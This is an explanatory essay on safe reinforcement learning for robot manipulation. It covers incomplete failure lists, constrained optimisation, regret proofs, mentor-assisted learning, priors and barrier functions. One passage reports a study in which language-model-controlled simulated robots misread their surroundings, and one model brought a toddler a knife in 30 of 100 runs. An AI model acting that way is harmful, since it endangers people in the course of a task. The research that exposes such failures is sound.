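# Learning safe robot manipulation without a complete list of failures

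## Background: how robots learn manipulation and why failure lists are incomplete

Robot manipulation is the handling of objects by a robot, such as grasping, pouring, pushing, inserting or stirring. An engineer can program these movements by hand or train the robot to imitate recordings of a person performing them. In reinforcement learning, the robot instead tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and gradually shifts toward actions that score well. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes its goal as the highest possible performance within safety constraints that hold both during and after training.

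Current robots still learn mainly by imitation. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the usual way to adapt a large robot model (a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements) is to fine-tune it on examples from the target robot. The survey adds that reinforcement learning from deployment has only recently become practical at scale. In *π∗0.6* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence used this kind of learning to improve a model that folds laundry in real homes, makes espresso and assembles boxes. The failure rate fell by roughly half on some of the hardest tasks, but many failures remained.

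### A robot learns to stir

Ak, Aksoy and Sariel (2023), in *Learning Failure Prevention Skills for Safe Robot Manipulation*, trained a Baxter humanoid robot in a simulator to stir a bowl with a spoon. Forty small balls stood in for the food. This set-up is simple enough to illustrate all the basic concepts.

The *state* is the information the robot uses to choose its next move. Here it consists of the spoon's position relative to the bowl and a clock value that marks the point in the stirring cycle. An *action* is a small displacement of the spoon in the plane of the table. After each action, the simulator computes a *reward* by adding up how far the balls still in the bowl have moved in the last 50 milliseconds. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, in this case a neural network. States, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities that an action leads from one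 state to another, make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

A greedy robot would make whichever stroke moved the most balls right now, even if that stroke left the spoon jammed against the rim. To prevent this, training aims at the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less. The *value function* gives that sum for each starting state s, on average, if the robot follows policy π:

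V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Ak and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps (five seconds) ahead counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

The robot has to estimate this function, and the part of the program that does so is the *critic*. Suppose the critic values a certain stroke at 10. The robot makes the stroke, collects a reward of 0.3, and reaches a situation that the critic values at 9. This gives a new estimate of 0.3 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.21 for the stroke, so the critic lowers its value a little toward that figure, and the policy becomes slightly less likely to make the stroke. Repeated over many steps, these updates carry information about a bad outcome back to the actions that led to it. A safety critic, which learns to estimate the probability of future failure after an action, can use the same kind of update.

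All this requires *exploration*, since the robot cannot evaluate strokes it has never made. Ak and colleagues added random noise to the spoon's movements and reduced it as training went on. One skill took 1,500 runs of 500 steps each, or more than ten hours of simulated stirring. Random movements do no damage in a simulator, but on a physical robot they can violate safety limits and break something. Puze Liu, Davide Tateo and colleagues warn in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) that such violations often end in a major system failure.

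A robot that learns by exploring has to try actions it does not yet understand, and some of them may destroy it or leave it stuck. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) calls this the problem of safe exploration. The paper argues that a hard-coded override, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground, is adequate when there are few possible failures and the designers can name them all, but probably not for something like a search-and-rescue robot.

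### Where the list of failures enters

A *failure mode* is a distinct way in which a task can go wrong. For the stirring robot, failure modes include spilling the contents, sliding the bowl away and tipping it over. Designers can build a list of failure modes into a learning system through the reward, constraints or training examples.

The most direct way to teach a robot to avoid known failures is through the reward. Ak and colleagues trained what this literature would call a compound skill, a single policy that learns from the task reward and all the safety rewards at once. They added three terms to the stirring reward, one each for sliding, overturning and spilling. Each term was worth 1 while that risk was absent and 0 while it was present. A failure without its own term changes the score only if it interferes with the stirring. Even for listed failures, if vigorous stirring adds more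 to the score than spilling subtracts, the best-scoring policy stirs vigorously and spills. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that somebody has to tune the weights on the reward terms, and that even then the penalties do not guarantee that the robot respects any particular limit.

Constraints separate the two aims. In a *constrained Markov decision process* each action produces a cost as well as a reward, and the problem becomes:

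maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards under policy π, C(π) is the corresponding sum of costs, and d is the limit. If the cost is 1 whenever a ball leaves the bowl and 0 otherwise, with no discounting and d set at 2, a policy that loses five balls per run is not allowed, however well it stirs. A common way to solve the problem is to train on the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is a penalty weight. The algorithm adjusts λ itself, raising it while the robot exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit.

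However, the limit applies to an average, so a robot that stirs cleanly nine times and throws out twenty balls on the tenth run also meets it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven versions of the constraint. Some are stricter. One caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and another allows no violation at any step. But all seven take a cost function or a set of unsafe states as an input, and none specifies where that input comes from. When there are several dangers, each usually has its own cost function.

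The list of failures can also enter through the training data. *FailSafe* (2025), which generates failures to train robot models on recovery, lists every failure mode in a configuration file, with its size and the stage of the task at which it may occur. In its three modes, the gripper is in the wrong place, is at the wrong angle, or does nothing. *Guardian* (2025), which trains a model to detect failures, uses a longer list. It includes five kinds of planning error, such as a missing step or steps in the wrong order, and further kinds of execution error. A model trained on these examples may well recognise a failure outside the list, but the training doesn't ensure it.

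### Why the list stays incomplete

Designers can finish part of the list of failures because they know how the robot's joints move and how far. Liu and colleagues, in Robohub, show how to write joint limits and collisions with fixed obstacles as equations and then restrict the robot to movements that respect them. In its basic form, their method requires constraints that depend only on things the robot controls directly, such as the positions and speeds of its joints. It can be extended to things the robot doesn't control directly, such as soup, the bowl, or a child who walks past and bumps the table. The assurance is then weaker, because each step may be safe while the whole movement is not.

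A factory can arrange for parts to arrive where the robot expects them. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University argues in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that homes are less predictable because clothes, toys, furniture, people and pets move around. Startups have begun to test humanoid robots in homes, but experts told CBS News for *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that wider adoption will take years.

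When a robot stirs, failures depend mostly on the combination of vessel, contents and surface. Thick batter can drag a bowl along with the spoon, while thin soup spills over the rim. A heavy bowl can slide on a wet counter, and a light one can tip on a rubber mat because the mat holds its base in place. Twenty vessels, twenty kinds of contents and ten surfaces make 4,000 cases, so a designer who tests a few dozen will miss any failures that occur only in the others. The test setup can also prevent some failures from occurring. When Ak and colleagues held the simulated bowl in place, they saw only spilling; sliding and overturning appeared after they let it move.

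Most of the 4,000 cases end in a spill, a slide, a tip or a breakage, so they can be grouped into far fewer failure modes. *FailSafe* similarly proposes three modes meant to cover most errors of motion. Broad categories cover more failures, but they are harder to turn into something a sensor can detect. For example, "the gripper was in the wrong place" describes many accidents but does not separate a harmless miss from hot soup on the floor. The seriousness of a failure also depends on the setting. Ak and colleagues rank sliding as the least important of their three failures, but note that on a stove it would matter more than spilling. Amodei and colleagues raised the same difficulty with a robot that carries a box across a room and has a vase in its way. A designer can penalise breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and it may not be feasible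 to find and penalise every such disruption.

A large language model trained on descriptions of most kitchen accidents might be able to supply the missing entries, but a longer list would not help a robot that misreads the scene. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved safely when asked about the situations in text. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, a failure that would be on anybody's list. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these are not everyday rates.

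### Four degrees of ignorance

"Unknown failure" can mean quite different things, and a method that copes with one may be useless against another.

In the easiest case, the designers know both the failure and its cause, so the robot doesn't need to learn to avoid it. For example, if an elbow joint breaks when it turns past a certain angle, they prevent it from turning that far.

Often, however, the designers can recognise a failure without knowing which actions cause it. A camera can detect a ball on the table, but it is much harder to tell which of the last fifty strokes put it there, or whether the same strokes would be harmless in a deeper bowl. In this case the robot receives only a *failure signal*, a yes-or-no indication of whether a failure has just happened, and has to learn from experience which actions lead to failure. Most safe reinforcement learning methods address this situation.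 They don't need a list of causes, but someone still has to decide which events trigger the signal.

There are also failures that nobody anticipated but that a person or sensor detects when they occur. A person may see a bowl creeping toward the edge of the table, or a force sensor may give a reading far outside its normal range. An engineer can then define a signal for that failure, after which learning to avoid it becomes an ordinary learning problem. However, the first occurrence has already done damage, which may be as minor as a puddle or as serious as a burn.

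The worst failures are those that nothing in the system registers. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a study of how robot models recover from mistakes, describes a policy that failed to grasp a black bowl but kept moving its empty gripper toward the plate as if it were carrying the bowl. The researchers saw the mistake, but the robot had no signal to learn from. Amodei and colleagues warned that a safety check that relies on a trained model may also fail silently when its input is *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the model's training data. More practice does not correct these failures, because the robot records them as successes.

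### Two claims, and four meanings of "faster"

Ak and colleagues give two testable reasons for teaching safety in pieces. First, they say that listing all the failures beforehand is "not easy" in unstructured surroundings, though their design depends on the stronger claim that any such list will miss failures that turn up after the robot has learned its task. Second, training on many safety objectives at once makes learning harder. They propose a base skill trained only to complete the task, plus a separate prevention skill for each failure mode, which takes over when the risk of that failure is high.

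The second claim is somewhat plausible. With the three safety terms described above, a spoon that never moves can collect the full safety reward at every step, so a robot learning a compound skill has to discover that stirring is worth the risk. Robohub also reports that building constraints into the learning process often slows it down, though this concerns constraints in general and not their number. But a penalty for spilling might instead save time by steering the robot away from wild strokes that would never stir well.

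Whether learning is "harder" or "slower" depends on which of at least four measures is used. *Steps to task competence* is the number of training steps before the robot performs the task to a fixed standard, safely or not. *Failures during training* is the number of failures, such as spills and broken bowls, that occur in training. *Total training steps including safety training* is the number of steps until the robot has learned both the task and the safety behaviour. *Extra training per new failure mode* is the further training needed when someone discovers a new failure after both have been learned.

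In an invented example, one team trains a compound skill to stir without spilling or sliding. Another trains a base skill and then two prevention skills, starting each prevention run in a risky position so that the robot gets enough practice. Both teams later find that the bowl can also tip over.

| Measure | Compound skill | Base skill with prevention skills |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to task competence | 500,000 | 200,000 |
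| Failures during training | 900 | 1,400 |
| Total training steps including safety training | 600,000 | 700,000 |
| Cost of adding one new failure mode | 600,000 steps | 250,000 steps |

The second team's robot learned to stir in less than half the time, but the first team's robot finished sooner overall and spilled less. The 500 additional failures hardly matter in a simulator, but on a physical robot somebody has to clean up after each one. The totals also depend on how incomplete the original list was. If no new failure modes turn up, the compound skill stays 100,000 steps ahead. After one new failure mode, it has used 1,200,000 steps, compared with 950,000 for the other approach, and each further discovery widens the gap.

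## Proofs about learning when the dangers are unknown

In the invented example, both teams find out about tipping because a bowl tips over. If the bowl had held boiling oil, they would have found out too late. Several theorists have asked whether a learner can avoid a disaster it has never experienced or been told about. It can't without some further assumption, and most of their work is about finding which assumptions are enough.

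### The Heaven or Hell problem

Suppose a learner has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) gives a harsher version, where one action is unboundedly good and the other unboundedly bad. A learner normally finds out about an action by trying it, but here a single wrong try decides everything that follows, so the learner can only guess.

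*Regret* is the total reward a learner misses over T steps by not acting as well as a reference policy, usually the best one possible. If each step gives a reward of 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, a learner in Hell has a regret of about T, and one that flips a coin has an expected regret of about T/2. Theorists usually aim for *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than T, so that the average per step shrinks toward zero. For example, a regret of √T is 100 after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step. The coin-flipper's expected regret is not sublinear, because it stays at about 1/2 per step.

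Some studies define good performance by comparing the learner only with the best action in the states it has reached. Plaut and colleagues point out that a learner in Hell does perfectly well by that standard, because all actions there are equally bad.

Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that mistakes are recoverable, either because someone resets the robot after each attempt or because the robot can get from any state to any other (*ergodicity*). Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, in sufficiently difficult environments, any agent guaranteed to become optimal in the long run will end up destroyed or incapacitated by the exploration that the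 guarantee requires.

### Two limits on learning alone

Liaw and Plaut study a learner that already has a policy for its task and only has to decide when to use it. In each of T rounds it receives an input x, a list of n numbers describing the situation. It can *abstain*, which always earns 0, or *commit*, which means running the policy. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, because a single action can do enormous harm but rarely brings a comparable benefit.

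The point x = 0 stands for the situation the policy knows best, where committing has a positive reward. The distance ‖x‖ from that point measures how unfamiliar an input is. Reward can change only at a bounded rate:

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

With L = 2, two soups that are 0.1 apart differ in reward by at most 0.2. The learner sees a noisy reward when it commits, but when it abstains it learns nothing about what committing would have done. Its regret includes every accident and every pot it refused to stir but could have stirred safely.

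Many standard algorithms begin by trying each action once. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can be infinitely costly on average. Let r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖, so that committing gets steadily worse with distance. A learner that always commits in the first round then has an expected regret of at least

E[ 0 − (1 − L‖x₁‖) ] = L · E[‖x₁‖] − 1

This is infinite if the average distance is infinite, which can happen even when every distance is finite. For example, let the distance be 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average, and there are infinitely many. Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds first doesn't help, and neither does committing blindly only with some fixed probability.

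Losses in a kitchen are finite, but with L = 1 and a list that stops at a distance of about a million, the first attempt still loses about 20 on average. Half of all first attempts lose only 1, so a designer who watched a dozen of them would probably estimate the average far too low.

Caution has limits too. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the familiar situation, where T is also the number of rounds, and a coin flip decides which of two worlds is real. In the benign world, committing always earns 1. In the harsh world, it earns 1 − LT at that distance. Rewards in the familiar situation are the same in both worlds, and both satisfy the bound on how fast reward changes, so the learner cannot tell them apart without committing.

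If the learner ever commits, it does so without evidence. Half the time the world is harsh and this one attempt loses LT − 1, so the expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2. If the learner never commits, it gives up a reward of 1 in every round when the world is benign, which is also half the time, so the expected regret is at least T/2. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, these bounds are 499.5 and 500. Both grow linearly with T, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. Liaw and Plaut conclude that a learner in this position should always abstain, although a robot that avoided accidents this way would never cook any food.

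*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) describes a similar pair of worlds for robots that plan with a learned model of what will happen next. The model predicts only the average outcome. In both worlds a crossing can reach the goal, but in one the robot sometimes gets permanently stuck. The average prediction is the same in both, so the planner behaves the same way and loses time in at least one. The minimum total loss is half the probability of getting stuck, multiplied by the steps left in the episode after a successful crossing. With a 10 percent chance of getting stuck and 80 steps left, that is 4 steps. The loss is small, but more data won't remove it as long as the planner uses only the average.

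### A cautious algorithm and its price

The proof that caution fails depends on inputs that lie farther away as T grows. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut show that sublinear regret is possible. Their algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the familiar situation and always abstains outside it. It divides the inside into n-dimensional cubes with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)) and records the average reward in each. It stops committing in a cube for good once

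average reward + uncertainty + L√n · w < 0

The last term on the left is the most that reward can vary within one cube. Suppose it is 0.1 and the average so far is −0.5. While the uncertainty is 0.6, the sum is 0.2 and the algorithm keeps committing, because the cube might still be worthwhile. Once further attempts have reduced the uncertainty to 0.3, the sum is −0.1 and the algorithm closes the cube.

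The algorithm is therefore cautious only at the outer boundary. Inside it, the algorithm treats every cube as usable until the data rule it out, and accepts some bad results, which the bound on the rate of change keeps tolerable. With T = 500,000 the radius is about 13, so no single attempt can lose more than about 13L. A larger T gives a larger ball, since a longer run has more time to make up for a loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is absolutely irreparable, because a long enough run can absorb any loss. The model is therefore a poor description of harms such as scalding a child, which later successes can't make up for.

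The expected regret is at most a constant times

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. Everything before the plus sign is the price of experimenting inside the ball. The rest is the reward missed by abstaining outside it, which depends on how often inputs fall there.

Learning takes far more rounds as the number of input dimensions, n, increases. Ignoring logarithms, cutting the average regret per round to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds when n = 1 and a trillion times as many when n = 10. The number of cubes grows exponentially with n. Ten divisions along each side make 10 cubes in one dimension, 100 in two and ten billion in ten. The algorithm has to test each cube separately because it does not apply what it learns in one to its neighbours. Liaw and Plaut suggest sharing information between neighbouring cubes,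 but do not expect this to remove the dependence on dimension entirely. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the method would need something else to reduce each scene to a few relevant numbers.

The simulations used one dimension and up to 500,000 rounds. A standard algorithm did well when committing was safe everywhere, or when distant inputs were dangerous but very rare. It failed badly when distant inputs were dangerous and fairly common. The cautious algorithm did well in every case, but it was given L and the noise level, which a robot in a new kitchen would not have.

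### Asking for help

A learner can find out about an action without trying it by asking a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. A robot that asked at every step would be under remote control, so the share of steps at which it asks should shrink toward zero.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, first prove that this is impossible in general. They divide the range of inputs into many sections and choose the right action in each independently, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help in another. Each wrong action carries only a small risk of catastrophe, but the risks add up. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action leads to catastrophe about once in 40,000 times. A learner that asks only a few hundred questions has to guess in nearly every section and is wrong in about half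 a million rounds. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million, even though the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

This happens even under *local generalisation*, the assumption that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, with a loss of at most L times the distance between them. The learner can avoid this if there is a limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The learner has to know a family of policies that includes the mentor's, and the family must have a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of situations for which the family contains every possible combination of answers. A family with a VC dimension of 5 cannot contain every pattern of answers across 10,000 sections. The inputs must also not be too concentrated on particular points, unless the family satisfies a stricter condition.

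The learner predicts the mentor's action and asks occasional random questions to improve its predictions. It also measures the distance from the current situation to the nearest one in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. If that distance is above a threshold ε, it asks the mentor and copies the answer. Good predictions keep the number of mistakes low, and the threshold limits the harm from each mistake to Lε. With enough time, the learner avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor.

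Plaut and colleagues extended the result to tasks in which actions affect later states and the learner also has to earn reward. Regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, a million steps require about 32,000 questions when n = 1 (3 percent of steps) and about 530,000 when n = 10 (more than half). They describe the algorithm as not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of distance, and existing detectors of unfamiliar situations are imperfect.

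The learner in these proofs never sees a reward or a failure signal, so nobody has to write a list of failures. In effect, the robot relies on the mentor to know what to avoid. But regret here is measured against the mentor's behaviour, not the best possible behaviour, so a mentor who carries hot soup past a toddler will teach the robot to do the same.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) comes closer to handling failures that nobody has described. Its agent considers many models of the world and judges each action by the worst outcome that any plausible model predicts. If an event has never happened, one of those models may predict that it would end all reward. An action that causes the event then has a value of zero, so the agent chooses another action, or defers to the mentor if every action has a value of zero. The designers don't need to be able to describe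 the event, but roughly speaking, the models must be able to detect it. The probability that the agent defers to the mentor again falls to zero over time.

### How much prior beliefs matter

A robot can also start with beliefs about how the world works, known as a *prior*, and update them as it gathers data. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tested how the prior affects safety during learning. A simulated agent had to cross a slippery bridge on a 20-by-20 grid. It could see which squares within two steps were unsafe, but it did not know how often its moves would go as intended. In the simulation, 96 percent did, and the other 4 percent slipped in a random other direction.

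Each prior worked like a set of imaginary past observations. The uninformative prior gave every outcome of a move equal weight. The weak prior counted the intended outcome 12 times and each of the others once. The strong prior counted the intended outcome 96 times, which matches the true odds. The agent rejected any move whose estimated risk plus a margin for uncertainty was above a set limit. If it rejected every move, it took the one that seemed least risky. The figures below are averages over ten agents that could move in four directions or stay still.

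| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Unsafe visits | Successful crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 1% | 1,500 | 417.9 | 506.0 |
| Uninformative | 33% | 500 | 54.2 | 404.3 |
| Weak | 33% | 500 | 32.1 | 424.3 |
| Weak | 1% | 500 | 0.5 | 384.6 |
| Strong | 1% | 500 | 14.4 | 407.4 |
| Strong | 0.33% | 500 | 1.1 | 421.3 |
| None (ordinary learning with a penalty) | None | 1,500 | 990.5 | 414.6 |

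At the 1 percent limit, the agent with the strong, accurate prior visited unsafe squares far more often than the agent with the weak prior. The weak-prior agent estimated a 6.25 percent chance of slipping onto a neighbouring unsafe square, when the true chance was 1 percent, so it kept an extra square away from the edge. The strong-prior agent correctly judged the edge to be within the limit, walked along it and sometimes slipped. When Mitta and colleagues tightened its limit to 0.33 percent, it was almost as safe as the weak-prior agent and crossed more often.

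A strict limit backfired with the uninformative prior. Every move near a hazard looked too risky, so the agent picked one at random. If that move did no harm, it then looked safest, so the agent repeated it. For example, one agent kept standing still beside a hazard until it slipped.

The weak prior's advantage also did not hold when the agent could move diagonally as well. At the 1 percent limit, the weak and strong priors led to 14.5 and 15.4 unsafe visits, but the agent made only 17.6 crossings with the weak prior, against 391.7 with the strong one. In all these runs the agent could recognise an unsafe square when it saw one, and the prior covered only how the agent moved.

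A prior that is wrong about the danger itself can do much more damage. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) gave learners a choice of two levers. In risky worlds, the lever that usually gave the higher reward also had some chance of losing 1,000 points. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, the catastrophe rate was 4 percent for a learner whose prior matched that figure and 65 percent for one that started out believing only 1 percent were risky.

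An *infra-Bayesian* learner, which did not assign a probability to the danger and prepared for the worse case, also had a rate of 4 percent. But when only 1 percent of worlds were risky, its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary learner with the correct belief.

### Five assumptions and a full pot

These studies rely on five kinds of assumption: tolerable early failures, a safe fallback, a mentor, similarity between situations, and prior knowledge. A learner can solve the Heaven or Hell problem with one answer from a reliable mentor, a little prior knowledge, or a way back from Hell. A safe third option keeps the learner out of Hell but does not get it into Heaven, and similarity helps only if the learner has some relevant experience. Most of the proofs therefore combine several assumptions. The example of a robot that has just picked up a full pot of hot soup shows how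 strong each assumption is.

If early failures are tolerable and the robot receives a signal after each one, it can discover the unsafe actions by trying them, and in some settings it can do so within a finite time. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* compares this to childhood, in which parents keep the surroundings safe enough to explore: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." The robot could practise with cold water and a moisture sensor on the floor. But cold water doesn't steam up a camera, and it moves differently from stew, so some failures would appear only with hot stew.

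Refusing to pick up the pot is a safe fallback, but stopping once it is in the air may not be, because the soup keeps moving when the arm halts and can spill over the rim. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier method for assuming that an emergency stop is available in every state. Their own fallback is a complete policy that is cautious but not necessarily good at the task. Such a policy might slow the arm gradually and lower the pot onto the nearest clear surface.

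Before each action, the robot adds the harm done so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking that action and then following the fallback. It switches to the fallback if the total reaches the limit. Suppose the limit is 20 millilitres of spilled soup and 8 are already on the floor. If the next movement and then lowering the pot could spill another 10, the robot may continue. If they could spill 15, it has to put the pot down now. Wendl and colleagues prove that this keeps expected harm within the limit throughout learning, with high probability. However, the fallback must be safe under every model of the world that the robot considers plausible at the start, so someone must first design a reliable way to put down full pots.

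The mentor proofs assume that nothing changes while the agent waits for an answer. A tilting pot can spill before anyone replies, so a robot should ask before lifting it, or at least be able to hold it level until someone replies. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm with which a robot learns to recognise and avoid irreversible situations, such as having pushed an object off a table, and to request human intervention only when needed. A robot handling hot soup would have to make that request early enough for a person to act on it.

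Two situations can seem similar even though only one is safe. When a pot 20 centimetres wide tilts by five degrees, the soup rises about 9 millimetres at one side. A pot with 10 millimetres of wall above the soup does not spill, while one with 5 millimetres does, although the two contain nearly the same amount of soup. Plaut and colleagues answer this objection by noting that a better description of the situation would place the two cases far apart. The robot needs only the distances, not the description itself, but the distances must still reflect the height of the wall above the soup and the tilt. This is hard to check when nobody knows what causes a failure.

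Prior knowledge can spare a learner dangerous experience. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book. Similarly, a robot that knows liquids run downhill can learn to keep a pot level without spilling soup. But that knowledge doesn't help with a loose handle, and a robot that is certain handles never come off has no reason to test the handle before lifting the pot.

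## Proofs about whether learning safety separately saves time

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* that, where early failures are tolerable, a robot can learn which actions are dangerous by trial, separately from learning the task, and that this is the easier problem. The robot only needs a yes-or-no answer about whether each action is unsafe, and a single failure is enough to rule an action out. Finding the best action is harder because the robot has to estimate how good each action is, and some error always remains.

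### Dropping an action at its first failure

The simplest case is a *multi-armed bandit*, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and no pick affects the outcomes of later ones. Suppose a robot has ten ways to stir. After each stroke it receives a damage signal D, which is 1 if something spilled and 0 otherwise. Arm a causes damage with unknown probability μₐ and counts as unsafe if μₐ > 0. The robot tries the arms at random and drops an arm for good the first time it causes damage.

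This rule never drops a safe arm, because a safe arm never causes damage. An unsafe arm lasts 1/μₐ tries on average. Castellano and colleagues define *exposure* as the number of times the learner picks an unsafe arm, whether or not damage follows, and prove that

expected exposure ≤ sum of 1/μₐ over the unsafe arms

If three of the ten strokes are unsafe and spill 50, 10 and 1 percent of the time, the bound is 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 uses of unsafe strokes. Only three of those uses cause a spill, because the robot stops using each stroke after its first spill.

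In *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) proved an early version of this result and contrasted it with the search for the highest reward, in which a learner has to keep trying inferior actions forever, though less and less often. One spill proves that a stroke can spill, but if two strokes earn 0.70 and 0.71 on average, no finite number of tries can show for certain which is better.

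In a real kitchen, almost any stroke will eventually spill, even if only once in 100,000 tries, so the strict rule would eventually drop all of them. Castellano and colleagues therefore also study a tolerant rule. The designer sets a maximum damage rate, say 10 percent, and a clearly acceptable rate, say 5 percent. The robot drops a stroke once its record is 20 times as likely under the 10 percent rate as under the 5 percent rate. The robot then needs around 150 tries to reject a stroke that spills just over 10 percent of the time, compared with about 10 under the strict rule. The tolerant rule may also wrongly drop up to 5 percent of the acceptable strokes, and it guarantees nothing about strokes that spill between 5 and 10 percent of the time.

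### A barrier that does not need the reward

Real stirring is harder than a bandit problem because a harmless-looking stroke can put the spoon where every later stroke spills. To handle this delayed damage, Castellano and colleagues use a *barrier function* B(s, a), which assigns a value of 0 or −∞ (minus infinity) to each pair of a state s and an action a. The value is 0 if, after the action, the robot has some way to continue without ever causing damage, and −∞ if some chance of damage remains whatever the robot does next.

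The two values come from log(1 − D), which is 0 when D = 0 and −∞ when D = 1. The barrier is the expected sum of these terms over all future steps, if the robot acts as safely as it can. Any chance of −∞, however small, makes the whole expectation −∞, so a good average cannot hide a small risk. The barrier satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which links the value of a pair to the values available one step later:

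B(s, a) = E[ log(1 − D) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions the robot could take there. The learning rule replaces the expectation with whatever the robot has just observed:

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − D) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′)

All values start at 0. Suppose a long stroke can jam the spoon against the rim. From there the robot can only pull or lift, and both flick soup out of the bowl. The first time the robot pulls, D is 1 and pulling gets a value of −∞. The same happens the first time it lifts. The best value at the rim is now −∞, so the next time a long stroke ends there, the robot marks the long stroke as unsafe too, before any soup spills on that attempt.

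A single observation changes the barrier completely and permanently, whereas an ordinary critic adjusts its estimates gradually. The barrier therefore learns quickly but depends on a perfect signal. One false alarm from a moisture sensor would rule out a safe stroke for good. If the state does not include the depth of the bowl, a spill from a shallow bowl would also rule out the same stroke in a deep one. Conservative safety critics, which have their own convergence theorem, store an estimated probability of failure that the robot can still revise.

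The update doesn't use the reward. Castellano and colleagues prove a *separation principle*, which states that for any policy, the value with the safety rule included equals the ordinary value plus the barrier. A barrier of 0 leaves the ordinary value unchanged, and a barrier of −∞ rules the action out, however much reward it would bring. A robot can therefore learn the barrier from damage signals alone and keep it when the task changes. A finite penalty, by contrast, can be outweighed by a large enough reward. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) uses the same reasoning to propose that reinforcement learning should include a damage signal alongside the reward.

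The principle separates two functions but doesn't require training them in separate periods. Each stroke produces both a reward and a damage signal, and one of the algorithms in the 2021 paper updates both functions after every sample. Ak and colleagues separate training further, because each of their prevention skills is a behaviour with its own training.

The barrier can also allow a fixed amount of damage, as *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) explains. If the robot may lose two balls per run, the state includes how many it may still lose, and the damage signal switches on only when it loses a third. The limit holds in every run, not just on average. The robot needs barrier values for each number of balls it may still lose, but some follow from others. For example, an action that is unsafe when the robot may still lose two balls is also unsafe when it may lose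 only one.

### How long it takes to find every danger

Let T be the number of samples the robot needs before every value in its barrier is correct. Castellano and colleagues prove that

E[T] ≤ (L + 1) · |S||A| / ρ · log(|S||A| + 1)

|S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, so |S||A| is the number of pairs to check. L is the *lag*, the largest number of steps the robot may have to wait before an unsafe action reveals its damage. ρ is a lower limit on the probability of any transition that can happen at all, and the proof applies it to damage as well. The logarithm is the natural one.

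The proof turns the problem into a series of bandit problems. The first group contains states where every action can cause damage immediately. The next contains states where every action can lead into the first group, and so on backward for L groups. One more group contains the unsafe actions in states that also have a safe action. Within a group, the proof treats each state-action pair as an arm. Each time the robot tries an unsafe pair, it discovers that the pair is unsafe with probability at least ρ.

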